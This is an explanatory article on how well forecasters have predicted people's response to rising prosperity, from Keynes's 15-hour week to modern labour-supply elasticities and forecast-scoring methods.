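# How reliably can experts forecast society's behavioural response to radical abundance?

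## What does it mean to forecast how people respond to abundance, and how can such a forecast be scored?

Forecasts of the social effects of prosperity predict how people will live once they are much richer. Economists, demographers and futurists have made them for well over a century. The best known dates from 1930, when the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour working week within a hundred years. Artificial intelligence has revived the subject. Some researchers expect transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most of the work people are now paid for, with economic effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or larger. They think it could bring radical abundance, in which output per person is many times today's and most material wants take little effort to meet.

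A forecast of life under abundance contains two claims, one about how rich people will become and one about their behavioural response, meaning what they choose to do as they grow richer. This includes how much they work, how they use free time and how many children they have. The claim about behaviour is a conditional forecast, which predicts what follows if a stated condition holds.

Suppose an economist in 1980 predicts that average income in her country will triple by 2020, and that people will then work 20 hours a week instead of 40. By 2020 income has tripled, as she predicted, but people still work 36 hours a week. She badly misjudged how they would respond to being richer. She could forecast income because she understood technology and investment, but that didn't help her judge what people would want, which she needed to know to forecast their hours.

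Public statements often combine a forecast of abundance with a forecast of how people will respond to it. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, reported Musk's prediction at a White House event that superintelligence and humanoid robots would raise living standards worldwide and would transform jobs without destroying them. Living standards could rise as Musk expects while many people respond by giving up work. Researchers face a related problem. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describe predictions about AI and the economy as "unavoidably, joint forecasts" of what AI systems will be able to do and how the technology will spread. To separate these, they asked economists, AI company staff, superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions) and others for their overall expectations, and then for forecasts of the same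 quantities under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. A respondent who doubts that rapid progress will happen can still state what it would do to employment.

### Measuring the response

A lottery winner has more money but the same hourly wage, and so less need to work. Economists call the resulting change in behaviour the income effect. A worker whose wage doubles from $20 to $40 an hour is also richer, but four hours off now cost $160 in lost pay instead of $80. The change in behaviour caused by this higher cost of free time is called the substitution effect, and it encourages more work. Theory alone cannot determine which effect is larger. How abundance reaches people matters because unconditional payments produce only the income effect, while higher wages produce both. Children take time as well as money, so higher wages also have opposing effects on family size.

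The income elasticity of hours expresses the net result as one number, the approximate percentage change in hours worked that goes with a 1% rise in income. For large changes, it is the logarithm of the ratio of new hours to old, divided by the logarithm of the ratio of new income to old. The invented economist expected hours to halve while income tripled, which implies an elasticity of about −0.63. The actual elasticity was about −0.10. Stating the forecast as an elasticity lets a judge score it even if income grows by a different amount than she expected. Had income only doubled, her elasticity would have implied a week of about 26 hours, which the judge could have compared with the real week.

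Work can be measured by hours or by the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The official US rate, as described in FRED's *Labor Force Participation Rate (CIVPART)*, covers the civilian population outside institutions such as prisons. Someone who works ten hours a week counts the same as someone who works sixty, so a country could adopt Keynes's 15-hour week without changing the rate. The rate can also fall because a population is ageing, even if people at each age behave as their parents did.

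Family size is usually measured by the total fertility rate. Our World in Data's *Fertility rate* gives the UN definition, which is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through all her childbearing years at the current year's birth rates for each age. No real generation does this, and if many women put off having children for a few years, the rate drops at once, even if they end up with as many children as they would have had anyway. The worldwide rate is 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990, according to the United Nations.

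Replacement level is the total fertility rate at which each generation replaces itself, about 2.1 in rich countries. *The end of high fertility* (UN Population Division, 2017) explains that this rate is above two because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls and some girls die before they can have children. The threshold is higher where mortality is high or the surplus of boys is unusually large. In 2024, 131 of 237 countries and areas, with 68% of the world's people, had rates below 2.1, according to the UN figures in N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*.

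### Rules for scoring

The social scientist Fred Iklé asked how to tell good predictions from bad ones in "Can Social Predictions Be Evaluated?", an essay written for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' Commission on the Year 2000 and published in Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967). Iklé argued that what matters most is whether a prediction helps people choose between courses of action. Coming true is not enough, because anyone can make trivial or useless predictions that come true. Whether a prediction helped is hard to check even afterwards, because people don't see how the option they rejected would have turned out, as when someone buys a Ford instead of a Chrysler.

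Forecasters have since made the checkable part of the problem much more exact. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gives its staff the template "With X% confidence, I predict [outcome] by [date]." The outcome has to be something a stranger could look up. The error is the difference between the forecast and the result on that date.

A forecast's error is hard to interpret without a comparison, usually with a rule that needs no expertise, such as "nothing will change" or "the trend will continue". In the same 1967 volume, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener offered two figures for world population in 2000. Extending current tendencies gave 7.2 billion, and their own considered projection was 6.4 billion. The actual population was a little over 6.1 billion, so their judgement removed roughly three quarters of the error in the trend figure. Alongside their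 main projections, UN demographers also publish a no-change scenario that keeps fertility at its current level, as Our World in Data notes.

Simple rules can also forecast better than experts. Economists expected US employers to add 86,000 jobs in November 2026, but payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). The economists missed by 92,000. Assuming no change would have missed by 6,000, and assuming the year's average gain of 71,000 a month would have missed by nearly 80,000. Finding out whether economists forecast better than these rules requires comparing them over many months, because the no-change rule would have done much worse than the economists in a month of strong hiring.

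Forecasts with probabilities attached must be scored over many forecasts for another reason. If an event given an 80% chance doesn't happen, the forecaster may still have been right about the odds. A forecaster is well calibrated if stated confidence matches results, so that about 80% of the events given an 80% chance happen. But calibration is easy to achieve without knowing anything. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives the example of predicting, with 50% confidence, that a fair coin will land heads.

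The Brier score deals with this by rewarding confidence as well as honesty. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over many forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% gets the best expected score by stating 70%.

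Numerical forecasts allow a similar test, because a forecaster's 80% ranges should contain the true figure about 80% of the time. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) applied both tests to language models' forecasts of 3,068 results from 39 economics papers. The forecasts were clearly more accurate than always predicting no effect, and their ranges contained about the stated share of results. Few old forecasts about prosperity include enough information for either test.

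### What gets in the way

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the "gold standard" as asking questions that nobody can yet answer, waiting for the answers, and then scoring the forecasts. But people who forecast their grandchildren's working week will not live to see the forecast scored. For such cases, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements. This gives quick feedback and may reveal who understands the arguments, but it cannot expose a mistake that a whole profession shares.

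The alternative is to score forecasts that earlier generations made, but many are too vague. Muehlhauser found a prediction from 1964 that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Scoring it requires first deciding what counts as a high-IQ machine. A 1987 forecast that 52.0% of German women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990 can be scored without such a decision. A forecast can give a date and still be too vague to score. *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the investor Vinod Khosla endorses Musk's claim that money won't matter in 2036, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance". It is unclear what would count as money not mattering, and the condition would let Khosla attribute a failed forecast to politics.

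Even a precise forecast can pass on one measure and fail on another. In the invented country, the working week fell from 40 hours to 36. If the share of adults with jobs rose from 60% to 70% over the same years, as more women took paid work, then hours per adult rose from 24 to 25.2 even though hours per worker fell by a tenth. A forecaster who had written only that "people will work less" could cite hours per worker to claim success, and a critic could cite hours per adult to call the forecast a failure.

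Real statistics diverge in the same way. In November 2026, the US participation rate slipped by 0.1 points to 61.8%, Xinhua reported, while Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, put the employment rate among people of prime working age at an unchanged 80.7%. The wording of a question can make a far larger difference. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses an expert survey that produced a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The later date also depends on businesses putting the machines to use, but a gap of 69 years is hard to explain by that alone.

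Forecasts can also change the behaviour they describe. Rochberg (1967), in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, asked whether predicting the future amounts to manipulating it. Iklé thought forecasters could in principle correct for this effect, and cited a method that the economist Herbert Simon had devised for elections. Suppose a candidate would win 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and each published point above 50% shifts 0.2 points of the vote to the underdog. If a pollster publishes 55%, the candidate will get only 54%, but a published forecast of 54.2% will be right because it already accounts for the voters it shifts. Iklé conceded that forecasters often lack the data to work out the reaction.

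Governments may react to forecasts about family size. UNFPA's *State of world population 2025* (2025) describes policymakers sounding the alarm over "population collapse" and governments taking drastic measures to persuade women to have more children. If such measures worked, the birth rate would be higher than the forecast that prompted them. It would be unfair to score that forecast as simply wrong if the forecaster had assumed unchanged policy, which is another reason to record a forecast's conditions.

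Muehlhauser observes that arguments about long-range forecasting rely mostly on anecdotes. Optimists list old predictions that look prescient, and sceptics list ones that failed badly, with Keynes's working week a favourite. Startling failures are memorable because they make good stories, while people tend to stop noticing correct predictions once they become part of ordinary life. The sociologist Daniel Bell, who chaired the Commission on the Year 2000, said this of predicted inventions, but added that people also forget the gadgets that never arrived. Remembered forecasts therefore can't give us a success rate. The solution is to choose which forecasts to score before looking at the results, for instance by taking every forecast in a given book or survey, but few people have done this. Muehlhauser found no sign that the organisers or funders of even the most prominent long-range exercises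 had ever gone back to check them.

Iklé was most interested in a difficulty that better record-keeping would not remove. He distinguished "data-prediction", which concerns the facts of a future situation, from "value-prediction", which concerns what those facts will mean to the people living in it. A school board can do both, since it can count next year's pupils and knows what an overcrowded classroom is like. A perfume chemist can predict a new compound's boiling point but has almost no idea whether anyone will like the smell. Forecasting how people respond to abundance is difficult in the same way, because what people do with riches depends on what they come to want.

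Iklé applied this to economic growth. Projections made in the 1960s assumed that people would keep choosing between more goods and more leisure as they did then. If by 2000 more people preferred a "stationary state" of the kind John Stuart Mill had defended in the nineteenth century, output would grow less than projected, and people would care less about the shortfall. The claim about prosperity therefore depends partly on the claim about behaviour. If a society takes its gains as free time, its income will grow less, and a judge who marks the income forecast as a simple failure will overlook why it was wrong.

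Values also shape what forecasters choose to predict. Iklé noted that the Commission's agenda was almost identical to that of President Johnson's "Great Society" programme of the year before, and he warned against pointing predictions "where our shoe hurts". Society's method of scoring changes over time, unlike a ball game's, and he admitted near the end that his opening question "still defies a clear answer". In one of his examples, the prevailing view a few decades earlier was that a population that stopped growing was a bad thing, but by 1967 many people favoured zero growth. The policymakers in UNFPA's 2025 report again treat low birth rates as an emergency.

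## Did working hours fall as Keynes and later forecasters expected?

Keynes published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) early in the Great Depression, to persuade readers that the slump was hiding a much longer rise in prosperity. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts notes in *The 15-Hour Week* (2021) that it began as an after-dinner talk for schoolboys. Keynes predicted that in a hundred years the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high. He then assumed an eightfold rise, for the sake of argument, and asked what people would do.

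Keynes based his forecast on a distinction between absolute and relative needs. People feel absolute needs, such as the need for food, whatever their neighbours have, but they feel relative needs only because meeting those needs puts them above their neighbours. Keynes admitted that relative needs might have no limit, but he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon and then turn to "non-economic purposes".

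The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?* explains that Keynes estimated people would want to work 15 hours a week, and implied that production would need even less. He thought habits formed over countless generations would leave most people discontented without a job, so they would share the remaining work in three-hour shifts.

Keynes wrote that a century might be enough to end the struggle for subsistence, or to bring its end into view, if there were no major wars and little population growth. Both assumptions failed, since the Second World War began nine years later and the world's population has roughly quadrupled. But incomes still grew as he expected. Crafts puts British output per person in 2011 at 5.15 times its 1931 level, although Britain grew more slowly than most other advanced economies. Keynes feared war and population growth because they could prevent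 prosperity, so they can't excuse his forecast of what people would do once prosperous. A better excuse is that he never firmly dated the 15-hour week. He gave a date for incomes, and warned that people would have to keep treating avarice as useful for "at least another hundred years".

Keynes also dreaded the age of leisure. He expected something like a general nervous breakdown, and thought that most of the rich people of his day, whom he called an "advance guard", had failed to find a good use for their freedom.

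### From the technocrats to the futurists

Some of Keynes's contemporaries went further. The American economist Stuart Chase collected their figures in *The Economy of Abundance* (1934), which The Roots of Progress quotes. The technocrats, a movement that wanted engineers to run the economy, promised every North American family $20,000 a year, about $400,000 in today's money, for a 16-hour week. The electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz foresaw a two-hour day. Harold Rugg, an educationist, estimated that 16 to 20 hours of work a week could support a minimum living standard ten to twenty times that of 1929. The inventor Buckminster Fuller calculated that four million Americans, each working 364 hours a year, could meet the whole population's survival needs.

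Probably not all of these were forecasts. Chase wanted to show how much capitalism wasted, and The Roots of Progress suggests that some of the writers were only describing what industry could produce with better organisation. A two-hour day can be possible even if everyone chooses to work eight hours and buy more, so such figures are not testable predictions of behaviour.

Predictions of more leisure revived in the 1950s, when rapid growth and the first computers made automation look unstoppable. *A dream of ease* (Granter, 2008) describes churches and academics worrying by 1958 that people had too much free time, while some commentators thought a three-day week was imminent. *The Elusive Leisure Society* (Veal, 2009) quotes the physicist Dennis Gabor, who in 1964 ranked the "Age of Leisure" with nuclear war and overpopulation as one of civilisation's three great dangers. Gabor expected this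 age to arrive within a generation. In 1965 Michael Dower, who later ran Britain's Countryside Commission, predicted that the basic industrial week would fall to 30 hours by 2000. He worried about what the extra cars would do to the countryside.

In 1966 Time's *The Futurists* reported what American experts expected of the year 2000. By one estimate, only 10% of the population would be working, and even families without a worker would receive $30,000 to $40,000 a year in 1966 dollars. John Fisher of Tempo, General Electric's think tank, thought that by 1984 people would spend 25 years in education, 25 at work and 25 in retirement. He expected work to be so scarce that holding a second job would become "as socially unacceptable as bigamy".

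The share of Americans with jobs rose instead. It was about 40% in 1966, while Veal's figures of 126.5 million workers in 1995 and 146.9 million in 2008 come to nearly half the population in both years. The sceptics among Time's futurists were also wrong about what people would want. They were sure that shopping from home by video phone would fail, because women liked to get out of the house and handle the goods.

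Kahn and Wiener's forecast of world population was more accurate than extrapolating the trend, but their forecast of working hours was less accurate. In *The Year 2000* (1967) they estimated that the average full-time American worked 2,000 hours a year, and calculated that post-war trends would reduce this to between 1,700 and 1,900 by 2000. But they thought it "probable" that people would start taking more of their gains as leisure, and imagined the figure falling below 1,500 or even 1,000. Veal observes that they gave no basis for this. In their scenario of a "leisure-oriented" society, people worked 1,100 hours a year over 147 days, and 70 to 80% of the population lived like gentlemen, devoting themselves to sport, chess, music, languages or philosophy.

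*The leisure revolution that never came* (Vanderkam, 2014) reports that American workers averaged about 1,800 hours a year in 1972 and 1,700 in 2011. These averages appear to include part-time workers, so full-time hours were higher. The trend that Kahn and Wiener calculated and then set aside would have been a much more accurate forecast than the scenario they preferred to describe.

In their defence, the forecasters offered the leisure-oriented society as only one plausible future, and they assumed that productivity would grow by 3% a year. Veal suggests that slower growth may explain why the leisure never came, since output per hour had risen by about 85% by the end of the century instead of the 150% they expected. Slower growth can explain less than half of the gap between forecast and actual hours. Cutting annual hours from 2,000 to 1,100 while output per hour rises by 150% implies an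 elasticity of hours with respect to output per hour of about −0.65. At that elasticity, the actual 85% rise would still have cut the working year to about 1,340 hours.

In a 1962 book, the political scientist Sebastian de Grazia warned that wise men had predicted more free time every half-century since the Industrial Revolution, and that all of them had been wrong. Yet a November 1967 newspaper article, reproduced in Gizmodo's *16-Hour Work Week by Year 2020 (1967)*, reports that he forecast an average week of 31 hours, or perhaps only 21, by 2000, and of 26 or even 16 hours by 2020. The average American week was still 34.2 hours when Vanderkam wrote in 2014. De Grazia's range for 2000 was ten hours wide, and even its upper end was a few hours too low.

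### How confident were they?

Few writers predicted a leisure society outright, though people now tend to remember this period as one of naive faith in its arrival. Veal reviewed 70 works, most published between the 1920s and the 2000s, and found only three writers who had made the prediction: Alfred Lloyd in 1922, the journalist David Dempsey in 1958, and Gabor. Many of the others treated leisure as a threat or a social problem. A few, such as the sociologist Kenneth Roberts in 1970, thought the leisure society had already arrived, though Roberts had changed his mind by 1978. None of the writers said how short the working week would have to be for a society to count as a leisure society.

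But Veal also found that nearly all of these writers expected working hours to keep falling, which is the forecast that matters here. They rarely asked whether hours would fall, but they disagreed about whether this would be good for people, so their reputation as utopians is mostly undeserved.

One of the most extravagant predictions from the period seems to be a misquotation. In *The Overworked American* (1991), the economist Juliet Schor recalled an estimate that Americans could by then have a 20-hour week, a six-month working year or a standard retirement age of 38. Her source was a magazine article that mentioned testimony to a Senate subcommittee in 1967. Veal tried to trace the testimony but failed. The witness was almost certainly Juanita Kreps, an economist at Duke University who testified to the U.S. Senate that June. Kreps calculated that by 1985 Americans could have a 22-hour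 week, a 27-week working year or retirement at 38 if they kept output per person at its 1965 level and took all further growth as free time, but she told the senators that this was "not likely".

Kreps also projected a more realistic case, in which Americans took a third of their growth as leisure, roughly as they had since 1900. That gave a 37.5-hour week and a 48-week year in 1980, or 1,800 hours. The actual number, inferred from Vanderkam's figures, was between 1,700 and 1,800. Later writers remembered only Kreps's upper limit, but she came far closer than the futurists with this case because she assumed that people would keep dividing their gains as they had before.

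### The doubters

A few writers questioned whether hours would keep falling. John Kenneth Galbraith pointed out in 1967 that the average industrial week in America had hardly changed in thirty years, while real weekly earnings had nearly doubled. He concluded that people would work longer as their incomes rose. In his radio talk *Leisure time crisis*, Ross Wilhelm said that those who feared a glut of free time were overestimating how far the working week would shrink.

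Gilbert Burck argued in *Fortune* in 1970 that the time saved in making goods would go into providing services such as health care and education, where productivity rises slowly. He projected that the American labour force would grow by 20 million between 1968 and 1980, and that private and government services would account for 17 million of the increase. According to Veal, the labour force grew by 22 million, and services accounted for 21 million of that.

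The Swedish economist Staffan Linder argued in *The Harried Leisure Class*, also published in 1970, that people feel more hurried as they grow richer, because they buy more things and need time to use and maintain them. He doubted that many people would ever have time they couldn't fill, and expected those who did to take on extra work and spend the money.

The doubters were closer to the truth than the futurists, though how close depends on the statistics used. Vanderkam's figures contradict Galbraith, showing that American hours kept falling after 1972, at about half the earlier rate. Leete-Guy and Schor (1992) found in *The Great American Time Squeeze* that the annual hours of employed Americans, including work done at home, rose by about 140 between 1969 and 1989. Neither series shows anything like a three-day week. In a later book, *Whatever Happened to the Leisure Society?*, Veal concluded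 that the trend towards shorter hours petered out in the last quarter of the century.

### The working week in Britain

Britain, Keynes's own country, is the fairest place to test his forecast. Crafts estimates that British men with jobs worked 2,500 hours in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011, after allowing for holidays, sickness, strikes and part-time work. Spread over 52 weeks, that is a fall from 48.1 hours a week to about 35. Keynes expected a 15-hour week by 2030, or 780 hours a year, which would be 69% below the 1931 level. By 2011, four fifths of the way to his date, hours had fallen by 26%. At the same average pace, the working week would still be about 33 hours in 2030.

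The income elasticity of hours gives a second test. A fall from 48.1 hours a week to 15 while income rises eightfold implies an elasticity of −0.56. At that elasticity, the 5.15-fold rise in Britain's income by 2011 would have cut the week to about 19 hours. Keynes was right that richer people would choose to work less, but the actual elasticity was about −0.19, a third of what he assumed.

Extrapolating from past trends would have given Keynes reason to doubt his forecast of a 15-hour week. Ausubel and Grubler traced British working lives back to 1856 and calculated that, if the long-term trends continued, the working week might still average 27 hours by 2050, twenty years after Keynes expected it to reach 15.

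Keynes also chose the wrong group, the idle rich of 1930, as a preview of the future. Well-educated men later became some of the hardest workers. In 1974 highly educated British men averaged 320 minutes of paid work a day over a seven-day week, compared with 356 for men with little education. By 2014 the highly educated men worked slightly more, at 332 minutes compared with 318. Kreps had told the senators in 1967 that Americans with higher incomes seemed to work longer hours.

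### Free time over a whole life

Crafts argues that the working week is a poor measure of free time because it ignores retirement. He therefore calculated how a 20-year-old man could expect to spend the rest of his life if death and retirement rates stayed as they were when he was 20. Allowing eight hours a night for sleep leaves 5,844 waking hours a year. In 1931 such a man could expect to live another 47.1 years, including 4.7 in retirement. If he worked 2,500 hours a year until he retired, he would do 106,100 hours of paid work and have 169,152 waking hours for everything else.

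By 2011 he could expect to live another 59.4 years, 16.4 of them in retirement, and to work 1,840 hours a year. He would spend 79,175 hours in paid work and have 267,959 other waking hours, an increase of 58% in the latter. His years at work had barely changed, from 42.4 to 43.0. More than two thirds of the extra waking time outside work fell in retirement, and more than half of the rest came from holidays, which grew from 2.2 to 5.8 weeks a year.

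Keynes did not forecast retirement or life expectancy, so Crafts constructed a forecast for him. Crafts assumed that men would work 780 hours a year until 65 and then stop. He also assumed that death rates would settle at their 1961 level, because demographers in the 1930s expected longevity to stop rising around then. On these assumptions, time outside paid work would have risen by 53%. Crafts concludes that the actual increase exceeded anything Keynes might have predicted.

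This comparison makes Keynes look more accurate than he was, because an underestimate of how long men would live offsets an overestimate of how far their working hours would fall. Combining his 780-hour year with the life expectancy and retirement of 2011 gives about 313,600 hours outside paid work, an increase of 85% compared with the actual 58%. Nearly three quarters of the actual gain came from men living about 12 years longer, which was hardly a choice they made as they grew richer. Retiring earlier was more of a choice, but Crafts attributes only 2.9 of the 11.7 extra years of retirement to it and the other 8.8 to longer life.

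The result also depends on the method. Crafts finds that retirement lengthened by 8.0 years instead of 11.7 when he uses the death and retirement rates that each generation went on to experience or is officially projected to experience. Kreps counted American men's hours from birth and found that a boy born in 1960 would do about 6,900 more hours of paid work in his life than one born in 1900, even though the working year had become much shorter. This is probably partly because boys had become less likely to die before or soon after reaching working age.

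Not all of the time outside paid work is leisure. Crafts separates out home production, meaning unpaid work such as cooking, cleaning and repairs.

| Expected waking hours for a man aged 20 | 1931 | 2011 | Crafts's version of Keynes's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 106,100 | 79,175 | 35,233 |
| Home production | 12,183 | 44,496 | 13,025 |
| Leisure | 156,969 | 223,463 | 245,695 |

Leisure alone rose by 42%, less than the 57% that Crafts thinks Keynes would have expected, because men's unpaid work more than tripled. The 1931 figure for unpaid work is an educated guess, since suitable British time diaries begin only in the 1970s. Crafts assumed that men before retirement did half as much housework in 1931 as in 1971. Assuming a quarter or three quarters instead changes the rise in leisure to 37% or 48%, each still below the forecast made on the same assumption. Crafts suspects that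 Keynes might have preferred this outcome to his own prediction, because he so feared an excess of free time.

### Women's jobs and housework

Men did more at home partly because their wives had taken jobs. Keynes was writing about men's work, and few people in 1930 would have expected many more wives to take jobs. The share of married British women in the labour force had stayed at about 10% from 1901 to 1931, and many people regarded a working wife as a sign of hardship, which implied that fewer wives would work as Britain grew richer. Instead, 49% of married women were employed by 1971, many of them part-time.

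In the United States at least, most of the fall in working hours disappears when women are included. Ramey and Francis's *A Century of Work and Leisure* found that Americans of prime working age averaged essentially the same hours of paid work after a century of economic growth, because women's increase offset men's decrease. People aged 14 to 24 did far less paid work, but spent most of the time they gained in school.

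Time's futurists also expected unpaid work to shrink, with household robots cooking, washing up, vacuuming and mowing the lawn by 2000. Simpler machines had already been spreading for decades. According to figures that Crafts cites, American women aged 25 to 54 did 45.9 hours of home production and 10.1 hours of paid work a week in 1930. By 1970, when most homes had a refrigerator and a washing machine, they did 39.1 and 15.7 hours. Men went from 5.8 hours of home production and 44.7 of paid work to 12.0 and 40.1. American output per person more than doubled over those forty years, but women's total weekly hours fell only from 56.0 to 54.8, and men's rose from 50.5 to 52.1.

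The sociologist Joann Vanek compared time-use surveys in *Time Spent in Housework* (1974) and found that full-time housewives did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s. The average for all women fell because more of them had jobs, and women with jobs did much less housework.

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan explained Vanek's puzzle in *More Work for Mother* (1983). Machines made each task easier, but families came to expect cleaner clothes and better meals. Wives also took over work that servants, laundresses, husbands and children had once done. For example, a family that had sent its laundry out might buy a washing machine, and the wife would then do the laundry herself.

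Women's housework fell by about 18 hours a week between 1900 and 2005, with two thirds of the fall coming after 1965, according to Valerie Ramey's separate 2009 study of old time-use diaries. Men's rose by about 13 hours over the same period. Ramey and Francis estimate that, after counting paid work, housework and schooling, the average American gained only four or five hours of leisure a week from a century of growth.

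## Why did higher incomes buy less free time than predicted?

Keynes was right that people would be able to afford a 15-hour week. Output per person in Britain was about five times as high in 2011 as in 1931, although men with jobs worked a quarter fewer hours. A man in 2011 could therefore have earned the average income of 1931 in about seven hours a week, and more than twice that income in 15. This calculation is rough because it ignores the growing share of people with jobs, but the margin is large. Men with jobs still worked 35 hours a week, and people took most of the gain as goods and services. According to Crafts, consumption per person rose 4.68-fold over the same period.

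### The choice between hours and consumption

Economists usually analyse this decision with a simple model, which Fukui (2026), in *Labor Supply Across Countries and Over Time*, sets out for students. A worker earns w pounds an hour, works l hours and spends everything she earns, so her consumption c equals w × l. Each extra pound she spends adds less to her satisfaction than the one before, and each extra hour of work bothers her more. She therefore adds hours until the satisfaction she gets from an hour's pay equals the discomfort of working that hour:

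u′(c) × w = v′(l)

Here u′(c) is the value to her of one more pound, and v′(l) is the cost to her of one more hour.

A pay rise changes the left-hand side in two ways. Each hour brings in more pounds, which encourages work (the substitution effect), but each pound matters less to her because she is richer (the income effect). Fukui assumes that u′(c) equals c to the power −σ, and that v′(l) is proportional to l to the power ν. The number σ measures how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption, and ν how quickly extra work becomes unpleasant. The percentage change in hours that follows a 1% rise in the wage is then approximately

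(1 − σ) / (σ + ν)

If a worker's wage doubles and she at first keeps her old hours, her consumption doubles too. If σ is 1, each pound is now worth half as much to her, but an hour earns twice as many pounds, so the two changes cancel and she has no reason to alter her hours. If σ is 2, each pound is worth only a quarter as much, so an hour's pay is worth half what it was and she works less. With ν at 1, her 40-hour week would fall to about 32 hours. If σ is 0.5 and ν is still 1, an hour's pay is worth 41% more to her, and she would work about 50 hours.

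Keynes's theory of absolute needs amounts to assuming a high σ, because he thought more money would mean little to people once they had met those needs.

### How large was the error?

Keynes's forecast of a 15-hour week implies an income elasticity of working hours of −0.56 if incomes rise eightfold, as he assumed. If incomes rise only fourfold, the bottom of his range, working hours have to respond much more strongly to income to fall to the same level.

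Most cross-country studies relate hours worked to output per hour, which resembles a wage, rather than to income. For one worker, income is the hourly wage multiplied by hours, so an income elasticity of e corresponds to a wage elasticity of e / (1 − e). The last column of the table gives the converted values.

| | Weekly hours | Rise in income | Income elasticity of hours | Wage elasticity of hours |
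|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes, lower income forecast | 48.1 to 15 | 4-fold | −0.84 | −0.46 |
| Keynes, higher income forecast | 48.1 to 15 | 8-fold | −0.56 | −0.36 |
| British men, 1931 to 2011 | 48.1 to 35.4 | 5.15-fold | −0.19 | −0.16 |

In the model, with ν at 1, Keynes's eightfold case requires a σ of about 2.1, which means that doubling a person's consumption reduces the value of another pound by 77%. British men behaved as if it fell by 61%. Had it fallen by 50%, their hours would not have changed. Keynes did not estimate this fall, and a fairly small error in it is enough to change the predicted working week from 35 hours to 15. If men kept responding as they did between 1931 and 2011, incomes would have to reach roughly 500 times their 1931 level before the working week fell to 15 hours.

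The 15-hour week that Keynes forecast for 2030 was shorter than the historical trend implied. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, reports that full-time American workers averaged 69 hours a week in 1830 and 47 in 1930. Another fall of 22 hours would have produced a 25-hour week by 2030, and another fall of the same percentage would have produced a 32-hour week. Friedman's view that the forecast was roughly consistent with the earlier pattern is therefore generous to Keynes.

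### A slow decline

For decades, many macroeconomists used models in which the income and substitution effects cancel, so hours stay constant however rich people become. They based this on the post-war United States, where hours per person showed no lasting fall. Boppart and Krusell (2020), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, argue that this was an exception, and that hours have fallen by a little under 0.5% a year across countries and through history. They worked out which preferences would let hours fall steadily while the economy grows steadily. In their working paper, Boppart and Krusell (2016) conclude that the income effect must outweigh the substitution effect, but only slightly.

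An earlier edition of Fukui's lectures, *Labor Supply Across Countries and Over Time* (2025), reproduces their estimates that hours per person of working age fell by about 0.45% a year between 1950 and 2015 in nine developed countries, and by 0.34% in all countries with data. At 0.45% a year, hours halve in about 150 years. If the British working week had shrunk at that rate from 1931, it would reach 15 hours around 2190.

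In a talk on the same research, Boppart, Krusell and Olsson (2017) tie the yearly fall in hours to productivity growth, so faster growth shortens the week sooner. Fukui puts American productivity growth at about 2% a year and the long-run fall in hours at about 0.4% a year, which implies a wage elasticity of hours of −0.2.

Recent figures suggest that the decline in working hours may be less steady than it seemed. Birinci, Karabarbounis and See (2026), in *Why Do Americans No Longer Work So Much More Than Non-Americans?*, find that hours per person have risen in other advanced economies since about 2000 while American hours have fallen. They note that Boppart and Krusell's own chart shows level or rising hours since then in every country except the United States. They attribute the American fall mainly to health benefits for people without jobs. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for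 people on low incomes, covered roughly 20 million Americans in the early 1970s and almost 100 million in the early 2020s. A forecaster who extended the post-war trends in 2000 would have wrongly expected hours to keep falling in Europe and to stay level in the United States.

Studies of individual workers would have been a poor guide to the long run too. They usually find that a higher wage leaves hours almost unchanged or raises them slightly, whereas history and comparisons between countries show hours falling as wages rise. *Reconciling Micro Elasticities with the Macro Decline in Labor Supply* (2026) attributes the difference to property income, which studies of individuals hold fixed but which rises along with wages as a country grows richer. This extra income lets people work less without raising the wage they give up for each hour off. The income effect needed to explain the gap is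 in line with studies of lottery winners.

### Do people in richer countries work less?

Adults in rich countries work less than adults in poor ones, as we would expect if higher income leads people to choose more free time. *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?* (Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos, 2016) gathered household surveys from 80 countries and based its main results on the 48 whose surveys ran all year, so that harvest seasons would not distort the averages. It counted the hours people had actually worked in all their jobs in a recent week. Adults, including those without jobs, averaged 28.5 hours a week in the poorest third of countries and 18.9 in the richest third. That gap is twice as large as the fall in American hours per adult over the twentieth century. A 1% rise in output per hour went with about 0.15% fewer hours.

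Historical data give the same figure. In *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work*, Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues (2025) compiled data from 1800 to 2025 for 57 countries and regions that together cover the world. Annual hours per worker fell from about 3,200 to 2,100 while output per hour rose 24-fold, and they estimate an elasticity of −0.15 (range −0.12 to −0.18). According to a summary by the World Inequality Lab, where they work, people used 35–40% of the rise in productivity to gain leisure (WID.world, *Past and future trajectories for labour hours, productivity, gender inequality*, 2025). Output per person therefore grew 15-fold, when it could have grown 24-fold if nobody had cut their hours.

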